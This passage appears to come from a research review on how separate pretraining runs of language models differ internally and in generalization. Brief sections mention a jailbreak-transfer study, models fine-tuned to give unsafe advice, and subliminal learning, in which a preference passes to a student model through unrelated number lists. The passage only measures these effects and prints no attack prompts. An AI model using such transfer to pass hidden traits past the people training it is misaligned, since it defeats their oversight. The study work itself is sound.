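Copying the outputs made the recipients' predictions much closer to the teacher's but did not improve generalization. Copying the representation raised all three recipients well above the 0.205 threshold. Underspecification can explain the difference. The teacher's outputs constrain the recipient on inputs that pretraining already covered, where many internal maps produce nearly the same outputs. A low KL divergence between two runs therefore does not guarantee that they will learn a new task equally well.

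The result for the third recipient is striking because ordinary training did not produce it. Yang and Park gave such models the missing statements about both groups after pretraining, and none of the 25 runs generalized.

Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Extra pretraining without a teacher left the first recipient's score at 0.10, and pulling both recipients toward their own earlier representations did not help. The researchers also used 274 runs as teachers for a single recipient. The recipient's score rose with the teacher's score after fine-tuning with the penalty on changing the representation, with a correlation of 0.70. In a test with 29 teachers, the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the recipient's gain.

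Most of the gain disappeared when Yang and Park removed the extra term during fine-tuning, so the recipient needed the teacher's guidance while it learned the new task. And 0.28 is far below the 0.90 that the true map made possible. Yang and Park also could not identify which property of a representation makes it good. Simple measures, such as how accurately the cities' coordinates can be read from it, hardly correlated with generalization.

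### Two-step questions in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated part of the study on the ten public Pythia runs at each of two sizes, 160M and 410M. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries, then fine-tuned the models on text giving each person's city and each city's country. For 240 of the people, the text also included a question about which country the person lives in, along with the answer. They then tested the models on the same question for the other 160 people, so the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05.

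After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the 160M runs and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the 410M runs. If the test had one question per person and errors were independent, the measured accuracies of ten runs with the same underlying accuracy would typically span about 0.11, so the 160M range may be due to chance. The 410M range is about twice as wide as chance alone would produce, but those ten runs include the two that failed during pretraining, which may have widened it.

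The copying experiment is stronger evidence. At 160M parameters, the researchers fine-tuned the lowest-scoring run to make its tenth layer, out of 12, more like that of a strong run. Accuracy rose to an average of 0.403 over four fine-tuning seeds, compared with 0.256 for a control that made the same layer more like the run's own earlier state. The worst of the four treated models beat the best control. Copying the second layer did not improve accuracy.

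At 410M parameters, the researchers copied two strong runs (the teachers) into two weak ones (the recipients). Using layers 20 and 22 of the models' 24 layers, accuracy rose from 0.28 to between 0.47 and 0.56 for one recipient, and from 0.37 to between 0.48 and 0.55 for the other. In 22 of the 24 combinations of layer, pull strength, teacher and recipient, every treated model beat every control. The researchers chose these settings after a first attempt with earlier layers and a stronger pull failed. As in the artificial world, copying outputs left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though recipient and teacher agreed on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

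A low score after ordinary fine-tuning does not prove that a run's pretraining went badly. One of the two strong 410M runs scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, near the bottom of the range, but 0.48 when fine-tuning included a penalty on changing its representation. Yang and Park selected it because of the second score. A run may have a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning spoils.

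All of these results measure generalization after fine-tuning, so they do not show how differently two base models would respond to an unfamiliar task without fine-tuning. The models are also small and the tasks artificial, and Yang and Park leave open whether the same thing happens in large-scale pretraining.

### Evidence above 1 billion parameters

The closest thing to a direct test at 1 billion parameters is the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, which measured how refusal carried over from safety training to new prompts. They tested the 75 DataDecide models of that size, after identical safety training, on 3,212 prompts that disguise a harmful request. They removed prompts that overlapped with the safety training, although that training included other jailbreaks. For every pair of models, they correlated how often each prompt got past one model's refusals with how often it got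 past the other's. The average correlation was 0.984 for two copies of one pretraining run, 0.811 for two runs of the same data recipe, and 0.779 for runs of different recipes.

Other experiments at this scale used tests that do not isolate generalization. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds and found that accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights changed. HellaSwag scores and the loss on Wikipedia text were relatively stable. This matches the pattern of similar loss and different abilities, but the benchmarks were not designed to differ from the training data in a known way. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* also tested verbatim retrieval in its 3B models. The warm-up on artificial data improved retrieval with two seeds and made it slightly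 worse with the third. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the Delphi runs on unfamiliar text, but they measured how far the predicted probabilities differ, not whether the runs learn the same rule for a new task.

A recent study of larger models suggests that some generalization is more predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They converted each rate $p$ with the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and found that the results lay close to a straight line:

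$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

For each pair of subjects, nearly the same line fit all five models, although they came from different developers and one was not a transformer. If models trained with different recipes generalize this similarly, we might expect two runs of the same recipe to do so too.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the fit was looser when Mukherjee and colleagues predicted a model's unsafe answers from the other four models, with a median $R^2$ of 0.67. In one case, the slope for OLMo-3 was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. Second, they varied the strength of the fine-tuning, so the rates on the trained subject differed widely. A line through widely spread points can fit well even if models with the same rate on that subject differ noticeably on another. Underspecification concerns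 those differences, and measuring them would require several pretraining runs of one recipe, which the researchers did not have.

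## Do separate runs work the same way internally?

Runs of the same recipe learn to represent much the same information, at about the same points in training. But they store it in different directions and sometimes in different layers, so a tool built on one run's internal signals usually fails on another until researchers realign it. The direct evidence comes from models with at most 410 million parameters.

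### How different weights can compute the same function

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. In Pythia-70M, the list has 512 entries. Each layer in turn reads from the list and adds its results back. The layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which each compute a single number.

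The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary, as long as their connections move with them. The directions in the residual stream are arbitrary too. Imagine a stream with only two entries. A word produces the signal $h=(3,1)$, and a later component reads it with the weights $w=(2,0)$, which gives $2\times3+0\times1=6$. Now rotate everything by a quarter turn, so that $(x,y)$ becomes $(-y,x)$. The signal becomes $(-1,3)$, the weights become $(0,2)$, and the result is still 6. The same holds for any rotation $R$, because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix:

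$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh)=w^\top R^\top R\,h=w\cdot h$$

The two networks behave identically, but their parts are not interchangeable. Applying the first network's weights $(2,0)$ to the second network's signal $(-1,3)$ gives −2 instead of 6.

Stretching the residual stream in one direction would usually change the output, because transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer uses it. Murphy and Brostow (2026) show in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that, with this rescaling, essentially only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale preserve the output. Neurons cannot be rotated into one another in this way, because each applies its own nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

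Reordering and rotation change the weights without changing any output, so different weights are no evidence that two runs behave differently. Two runs that predict different probabilities must differ by more than reordering and rotation.

### The same information at the same time

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal signals, without changing the model, to predict something about the text. If it works on new text, the signals contain that information in a form that a simple classifier can use. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the PolyPythias models for seven tasks:

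- parts of speech
- grammatical links between words
- the type of meaning each word has
- names of people, places and organizations
- which expressions refer to the same thing
- sentiment
- topic

For each token, they fed the probe a weighted average of the signals from all layers. They also penalized complicated probes, because an unpenalized probe can learn to map even random signals to the right labels.

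The probes' scores changed in similar ways during training across seeds. They began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until step 10,000, and then stayed steady on most tasks, except in the smaller models. Models above 100 million parameters encoded names and sentiment more efficiently than smaller ones, but size made little difference for grammar.

The study also reports subspace angles, which measure how far a probe's directions move between consecutive checkpoints. These angles had fallen to about 20 degrees by the end of training, so each run's representation was changing less. But the angles compare checkpoints within a run, and the study's correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 compare models of different sizes, so neither measures how similar separate runs of the same model are.

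Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds, but the probes support this only for the information the representations contain. Each run gets its own probe, which can adapt to whatever directions that run uses. In the two-dimensional example, a probe for the second network would learn the weights $(0,2)$ and do just as well as the first network's probe.

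*Logic Before Language* (2026) leaves the same question open. It measured how similar the layers within each model are to one another and found nearly the same pattern across three seeds after 10 billion tokens of training. But two runs could share that pattern even if the signals in their corresponding layers pointed in unrelated directions.

### Rotating one run onto another

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether a rotation can account for the differences between runs, using nine Pythia-70M runs and a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The toy model takes sequences of three kinds of brackets and outputs how deeply they are nested and whether they match.

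McCann first trained a sparse autoencoder on one run. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each internal signal from a few of them. Researchers use these dictionaries to look for features with a recognizable meaning. McCann then tested whether one run's dictionary could rebuild another run's signals. The score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average signal, and negative for anything worse.

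Next, McCann ran the same text through both models and found the rotation that best lined up their signals. If the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ hold the two runs' signals for the same tokens, this rotation is

$$R=\arg\min_{O^\top O=I}\|A_2O-A_1\|_F.$$

| Measure | Toy, before rotation | Toy, after rotation | Pythia-70M, before rotation | Pythia-70M, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | below 0 | 0.98 to 0.99 | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
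| Correlation of feature activity between runs | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | – | – | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The ranges cover different places in the network. The toy runs in the table share their input and output weights, but runs without shared weights gave similar reconstruction scores.

The Pythia rotations looked random. For a rotation in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance from no rotation is $\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$. The trace of a random rotation is close to zero, so with 512 dimensions the distance should be about $\sqrt{1024}=32$, and McCann measured 31.99. Knowing where one run stores a feature therefore barely helps predict where another run stores it.

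The high explained variance after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the toy model, the dictionary also reconstructed random noise that had the same mean and covariance as real signals, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that only aligned the directions of greatest variation could therefore score well even if the runs had learned different features.

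The second row of the table is a better test because it measures whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from near zero to between 0.25 and 0.44. Some features clearly match, but many do not.

In a third comparison, McCann trained a separate dictionary on each run and found that at least 99% of the features in Pythia's intermediate layers had a close match in the other run's dictionary, without any rotation. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which should leave the two sets of directions unrelated. The dictionaries may have started from the same random weights and many of their directions barely moved during training, in which case the match would come from the dictionaries rather than the models.

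McCann concludes that the runs compute the same function up to a rotation. The toy runs' outputs were almost identical, so this is close to true of them, but it cannot be exactly true of Pythia-70M, whose runs predict noticeably different probabilities.

Even the toy runs seem to differ by more than a rotation. McCann reordered and rotated the parts of four runs to match a fifth as closely as possible, then replaced the output of each of ten components with its average. The resulting damage in the fifth run correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage in the other four. Runs with nearly the same behavior therefore appear to rely on their components to different degrees, though imperfect alignment may explain part of the difference.

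### Applying one run's steering vector to another

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal signals to change its behavior. They can make one by averaging the signals for positive sentences and subtracting the average for negative sentences. Adding the result should make the model's text more positive.

McCann made three steering vectors in one run of a toy model and applied them unchanged to the other four runs. The vector for nesting depth worked almost equally well in every run, because the runs shared the output weights that read depth. The vector that suppressed the "invalid" signal needed about four times the strength in the other runs. The third vector, which amplified the signal for closing brackets, had no effect at low strength on the run it came from but reduced accuracy in the others by 18 percentage points.

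All three vectors (for sentiment, a choice between names, and the size of numbers) transferred badly between the Pythia runs, which share no weights. Each vector changed the other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as it changed its own run's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiment measured only how far the predictions moved, so it does not show that a vector for positive sentiment made the other runs' predictions negative.

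McCann recommends rotating a steering vector before applying it to another run, but did not test this on Pythia. Experiments with models trained with different recipes suggest rotation would help. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), rotation was the best of several ways to translate steering vectors between language models. On average, the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of faithfulness than vectors made in the receiving model.

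Murphy and Brostow tested 56 pairings of models from different families, such as Llama and OLMo. For each word, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They fitted a rotation between the two models' directions on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. Pushing a model toward "dog" also makes "puppy" more likely, so they compared each transferred direction's effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the receiving model's own direction. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% compares these correlations with those of the best linear map, which could also stretch the space. It does not mean that a transferred direction has 92% of the effect of the model's own.

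If rotation works this well between families, it should work at least as well between two runs of one recipe.

### Neurons and attention heads

Separate runs can order their neurons differently but cannot rotate them into mixtures of one another, so researchers can look for matching neurons one by one. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using the Mistral project's five GPT-2 runs at each of two sizes. They recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

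With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted the result:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\rho_{ij}^{m}-\max_j\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron $i$ with neuron $j$ of run $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{m}$ is its correlation with a random mixture. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis.

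Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the larger GPT-2 (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in the smaller GPT-2. Most universal neurons had a clear role. For example, one responded when the previous token contained a comma, another to medical text, and a third made the model less likely to predict years between 1700 and 2050.

The low share may understate how similar the runs are internally. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network can spread one feature over many neurons. Two runs could therefore represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, which a search for one-to-one matches would miss.

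Attention heads are much more consistent across seeds in when they form than in where. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M. These heads appeared around step 1,000 in every size. The curves tracking their development had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But in the 14M models, the strongest such head formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

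*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) found that attention heads that help the model interpret ambiguous words developed at a similar time across seeds, but not always in the same layer. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", a word that shows the lamb is food and not an animal. In all nine Pythia-14M seeds, this attention grew most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

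Reordering cannot explain this difference, because it only changes a head's place within its layer. The runs have arranged the computation differently, since a head in layer 4 can use what layer 3 has written to the residual stream and a head in layer 3 cannot.

The evidence that these heads matter comes from the original 14M run. Disabling two heads in layer 3, separately or together, removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's performance on ambiguous words than disabling other heads in the same layer. Rivière and Trott showed that similar attention patterns form in every run, but they did not repeat this test on the other seeds, so they did not show that every run depends on those patterns equally.

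### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. The main evidence is that larger vision and language models agree more about which things are similar. If a language model places a dog photo's caption closer to a wolf photo's caption than to a car photo's, a vision model tends to place the dog photo closer to the wolf photo too.

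The usual measures of similarity can exaggerate this trend. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes:

- Width. Models with longer lists of internal signals get higher similarity scores by chance when the number of test items is limited.
- Depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models offer more pairs, so their best match is higher even if the models are unrelated.

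Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer belong to their photos, and repeating the whole analysis many times. They count only similarity above what the shuffled data produces. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 photos with captions. For a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbors but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues think this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

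*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that overall and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the philosophical claim that models are converging on reality itself. Models trained on large datasets may develop similar structures because those structures are useful, so the similarity would not establish the claim.

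Murphy and Brostow's newer results support the hypothesis. They used a similarity measure corrected for width and compared layers at fixed relative depths, which largely avoids both problems Gröger and colleagues describe. In late layers, models from different families scored 0.78, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. But some of this similarity does not depend on what the layers have learned. When the researchers replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only the trained output weights, the score was still 0.57.

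Runs of the same recipe can test only part of the hypothesis. They share their data and architecture, so similarities between them could come from either and don't show that models trained on different data would find the same structure. Differences between runs are more informative, because changing the seed is about the smallest change a developer can make. If these runs differ internally, there is little reason to expect models with different recipes to be more alike. The mismatched features in Pythia-70M are evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis at that size, but the hypothesis is about more capable models.

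### What carries over to another run

Runs with similar internal signals can still behave differently. The Pythia-70M runs, for example, can line up well after rotation and still give different answers, because explained variance gives the most weight to the largest signals, while a small signal can determine which of two answers a model chooses. Runs can also behave similarly but differ internally, which is why, in Yang and Park's experiments, copying a run's outputs did not pass on its ability to generalize.

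Whether a finding from one run applies to another depends on the kind of finding. Trott distinguishes claims about what a component does, when it forms, where it is, how it interacts with other components, and what geometric structure it corresponds to. For runs that share a training recipe, the evidence that findings carry over is strongest for timing. For example, if previous-token heads form around step 1,000 in existing runs, they are likely to form around then in a new run. But a head found in layer 3 may be in a different layer in the new run, so editing layer 3 there could damage something else.

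Tools that depend on particular directions, such as probes, feature dictionaries and steering vectors, need realignment, even between checkpoints of a single run. McCann trained a dictionary on Pythia-70M at step 3,000, where its explained variance was 0.91. At step 143,000 of the same run, its explained variance was −0.86, and rotation raised this to 0.73.

Fitting a rotation between two models takes little compute, since it only requires running the same text through both. But many features still don't match afterward, so a detector for unwanted behavior that works on one run needs to be tested again on another.

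## Which source of randomness makes two runs differ?

Two training runs produce noticeably different models even if they differ only in their initial weights, only in the order of their data or only in GPU rounding. In the experiments that compare these sources directly, changing all of them at once makes little further difference. Initial weights may leave a trace that the other sources don't, but the evidence comes mainly from one family of small models.

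### Changing one source at a time

To separate the sources of randomness, researchers give each its own seed, then train many models while varying one seed and fixing the rest. Summers and Dinneen did this in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), training 100 small image classifiers for each source. GPU rounding has no seed, so they could only turn its randomness on or off. Nvidia's cuDNN library normally gives slightly different results each time, but it has a setting that makes them repeat exactly and runs about 15% slower. They also tested a small recurrent language model, an older design.

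| What differs between runs | Standard deviation of classifier accuracy (points) | Images on which two classifiers disagree | Words on which two language models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | – |
| GPU rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% | – |
| Dropout and other random operations | – | – | 17.3% |
| All sources | 0.26 | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6% | 17.7% |

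Changing any one source of randomness seems to make two runs differ about as much as changing all of them. Because the effects don't seem to add together, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the difference comes from each source.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also reports that initial weights and data order have similar effects on out-of-distribution accuracy. Across three data orders and five sets of initial weights, changing either one shifted this accuracy by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases, without affecting accuracy on familiar data. The particular combination can matter too. When Yang and Park crossed initial weights with data orders, neither alone predicted a good run.

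### How a tiny difference grows

For the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed the last binary digit of one weight in the classifier's first layer, which could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. In one such pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. Both models finished at about 90% accuracy, but models that started with only this difference ended up disagreeing on as many images as models with unrelated initial weights.

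This explains why the rows of the table are so similar. Any source of randomness that changes even one weight causes at least this much divergence. The effect requires at least one hidden layer, since linear models stayed almost identical throughout training. It is also weaker on easy tasks. On handwritten digits that the models classified with 99% accuracy, changing one weight caused disagreement on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when all sources varied together.

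Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when in training a small change has this effect. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network for a chosen number of steps.
2. Copy it and slightly change the copy's weights.
3. Finish training both with the same data order and no other randomness.
4. Measure how far apart they end up.

One of their measures is the loss barrier. They mix the two networks' weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ in varying proportions and look for the mixture whose loss rises furthest above the weighted average of the two original losses:

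$$\text{barrier}=\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big]$$

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 but the worst mixture has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4, and the two networks lie in separate basins.

For an image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier between the two trained networks. The same change had much less effect after just 0.5% of training, and halfway through, only very large changes had an effect. Reordering the neurons to match the two networks did not lower the barriers, so the networks had probably learned different functions rather than rearranged copies of the same one. Unlike in textbook chaotic systems, the distance between the networks did not grow exponentially, despite the name "butterfly effect".

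Summers and Dinneen seem to contradict this. They trained classifiers identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data before introducing randomness, and accuracy still varied nearly as much as when runs differed from the start. But their randomness continued for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues changed the weights only once. A network may recover from one small change but not from thousands. The studies also used different measures, and two networks in the same basin can still answer individual questions differently.

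Pretrained models are usually much less sensitive to perturbations, but more pretraining does not always make them more stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. They found a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on math problems.

### Does training erase the starting point?

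A run can be sensitive to its initial weights even if no set of initial weights is better than another. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether the initial weights affect average performance. They trained image classifiers with random initial weights at scales from very small to very large, using ten seeds per scale.

With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training images. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed this gap. With Adam, the kind of optimizer that most language models use, the gap was 4.3 points. With a well-tuned version of gradient descent, it was zero, and accuracy reached 94.2%.

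Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, helps explain the difference. If the decay strength is $\lambda$ and the learning rate at step $k$ is $\eta_k$, then a weight that receives no other updates keeps about this fraction of its initial value:

$$e^{-\lambda\sum_k\eta_k}$$

In one setting, the exponent was about −0.94, which would leave 39% of the initial value, and the accuracy gap was 17.4 points. With five times the weight decay, the exponent was about −4.7, which would leave less than 1%, and the gap fell below one point. Adam can erase the effect even without weight decay, because its updates do not preserve the balance between layers that plain gradient descent tends to maintain.

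These experiments varied the size of the initial weights, not the seed, and used only image classifiers. They also measured average accuracy, which can be the same for models that give different answers. Summers and Dinneen used a high learning rate and weight decay, which should erase most of the effect of the initial weights' size, but their models still disagreed on one image in ten.

### Subliminal learning

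A more sensitive test for hidden similarities between finished models uses subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a preference from a "teacher" by training on the teacher's data, even though the data has no apparent connection to that preference. For example, if a teacher that prefers dogs generates lists of numbers, a student trained on those lists becomes more likely to name the dog as its favorite animal.

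Earlier work by Cloud and colleagues explained how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same model. Suppose the shared model has weights $\theta$, and learning to prefer dogs changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. This also changes its outputs on number prompts by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to match the new outputs, using squared error as the loss, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

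$$\delta\cdot\big(\eta J^\top J\delta\big)=\eta\,\|J\delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

So the student's weights move toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even though the data is only numbers. A student with different weights has a different $J$, so its step may not point in a useful direction. The strength of the transfer can therefore indicate how similar two models are internally. Two pretraining runs with the same initial weights end with different weights, but if transfer between them is stronger than between runs with different initial weights, that suggests they still share some of the structure they started with.

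In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo used this effect to compare pretraining runs. They first fine-tuned a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and they kept 10,000 outputs that contained only well-formed lists. They fine-tuned a student on these and measured how likely it was to complete 50 new sentences with the animal. They also trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

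They repeated this with many training settings, most of which produced little transfer between different models. The table therefore shows how many students beat every control for the same pair of models and animal, and their typical gain, which is the increase in the animal's probability over a matching control.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them (points) | Largest gain (points) |
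|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia-160M: initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia-160M: data order only | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia-160M: neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo-1B: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo-1B: initial weights, different text collection | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo-1B: text collection, different initial weights | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
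| OLMo-1B: neither | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, far more often than expected by chance. It occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, so transfer does not require shared initial weights, data or architecture. In Pythia, sharing initial weights clearly increased transfer. Tang and colleagues compared all the students for the dog preference under matched settings and found that the average gain was 6.8 points higher for models that shared only initial weights than for models that shared neither.

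The median in the table is higher with a shared data order (1.9 points, compared with 0.8) because of the mix of animals. The dog preference transferred most strongly, and dogs made up about half of the successful cases in the data-order group but a fifth in the group that shared neither. For dogs alone, the median was 3.3 points with a shared data order and 5.6 without. The matched comparisons also showed no benefit from sharing data order.

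In OLMo, models with the same initial weights had no advantage over models that shared nothing. This difference from Pythia may come from the training data rather than the model family. The OLMo models trained on different text collections, which might remove an effect of shared initial weights that remains when models see the same collection in a different order, as the Pythia models did. The OLMo tests also used only one animal and a few models.

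### Limits of the subliminal test

Transfer is an imperfect measure of similarity because it can be much stronger in one direction than in the other and because it depends on how far pretraining has progressed. In most of the Pythia-160M runs, transfer from a model to a copy of itself was weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply, at a different time in each run. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop separately. For one Pythia-160M run, a statistical model that multiplied a score for the teacher's checkpoint by a score for the student's explained 97% of the variation in transfer of the dog preference. Transfer between two runs could therefore be weak because one is a poor teacher or the other a poor student, even if the runs are similar.

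The signal may not require much shared structure either. The researchers replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved only how often each number came first in a list. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer from a model to its own copy in the Pythia models tested, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

The advantage of shared initial weights disappeared when training instead used ordinary text written by the student and the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Every student in the Pythia comparison picked up the preference, and students based on the teacher's own model did no better than others. The teacher's probabilities include the animal's name even where the text mentions no animal, so the student can learn the preference more directly. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names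 sharply reduced the transfer.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

The same test shows that two runs can differ even when they share a seed. Tang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M again with its original initial weights, data order and version of the training software. Transfer between the new model and the original was only about as strong as between two models with the same initial weights but different data orders.

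The main known difference was the hardware: the original run used 32 GPUs and the new one used eight, which changes the rounding. This difference appears to have made the two runs diverge about as much as a new data order would, at least by this measure. The result fits the image-classifier results, but it comes from only one rerun, and the researchers did not compare the two models' answers or benchmark scores.

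A second rerun changed the recipe by accident, because it used a newer version of the software that lowered the learning rate more gradually. The rate reached its minimum at the end of training, at step 143,000, instead of around step 115,000. Summed over the whole run, the learning rates were about 6% higher. Differences between that model and the original therefore reflect the changed recipe as well as chance.

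### The mislabeled weight-seed models

The three "weight-seed" models in PolyPythias were meant to combine the original 160M model's data order with new initial weights, but by mistake they were trained from the original's initial weights too. Tang and colleagues traced the mistake to the first training step. At step 0, the models' random weights differed from the original's as much as expected. By step 1, they matched the original's exactly, so something had overwritten them. Some rows of the weights correspond to no real token and only shrink during training. In the finished models, these rows still pointed in the same direction as at step 1, which confirms that training continued from the original's weights.

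The discarded weights seem to have still affected training through Adam, which sets each update using running averages of past gradients. The first step had a learning rate of zero, so it changed no weights, but it still added a gradient to those averages. That gradient apparently came from the random weights that the software then replaced. As a result, the next saved update had a cosine similarity of only 0.67 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. By the end of training, the weight-seed models were about as far from the original in their weights as models trained with a different data order. This looks like the butterfly effect in a real language model, although hardware differences may have contributed.

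The weight-seed models therefore can't be used to isolate the effect of changing the initial weights. The companion "data-seed" models do share the original's initial weights and have different data orders, as intended. But contrary to their description, their data orders don't match those of the standard PolyPythias runs with the same seed numbers.

The weight-seed models had the same initial weights, so comparing them with the data-seed models can't show whether data order matters more than initial weights. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) suggested that it may, based on such a comparison in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*. They measured how far each training example moved a model's weights toward their final values. In most runs, literature was more influential early in training and scientific and technical text later. This pattern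 varied little among the weight-seed models and somewhat more among the data-seed models. That difference shows only that changing the data order affected the pattern more than a leftover gradient and rounding differences did.

Their main finding does not depend on these models, because the pattern also appeared in standard PolyPythias runs, where both sources vary. The exception was the 410M run with seed 3, one of the two with loss spikes. The mislabeling also doesn't affect the main benchmark comparisons by van der Wal and colleagues or the convergence results of Fehlauer and colleagues, who used standard runs with seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. To compare the two sources properly, researchers could use models like the two that Tang and colleagues retrained with new initial weights and the original data order. They could also rerun the original model on the same hardware.

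## Does convergence grow with model size and training data?

On ordinary text, the predictions of separate runs become more alike as models get larger, with disagreement falling by roughly a third when a model is made ten times larger. But when a task is hard enough that only some runs learn it, larger models can be less alike than smaller ones. Longer training also seems to make runs more alike, but in most of the evidence the learning rate was falling at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

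### The shared-target argument

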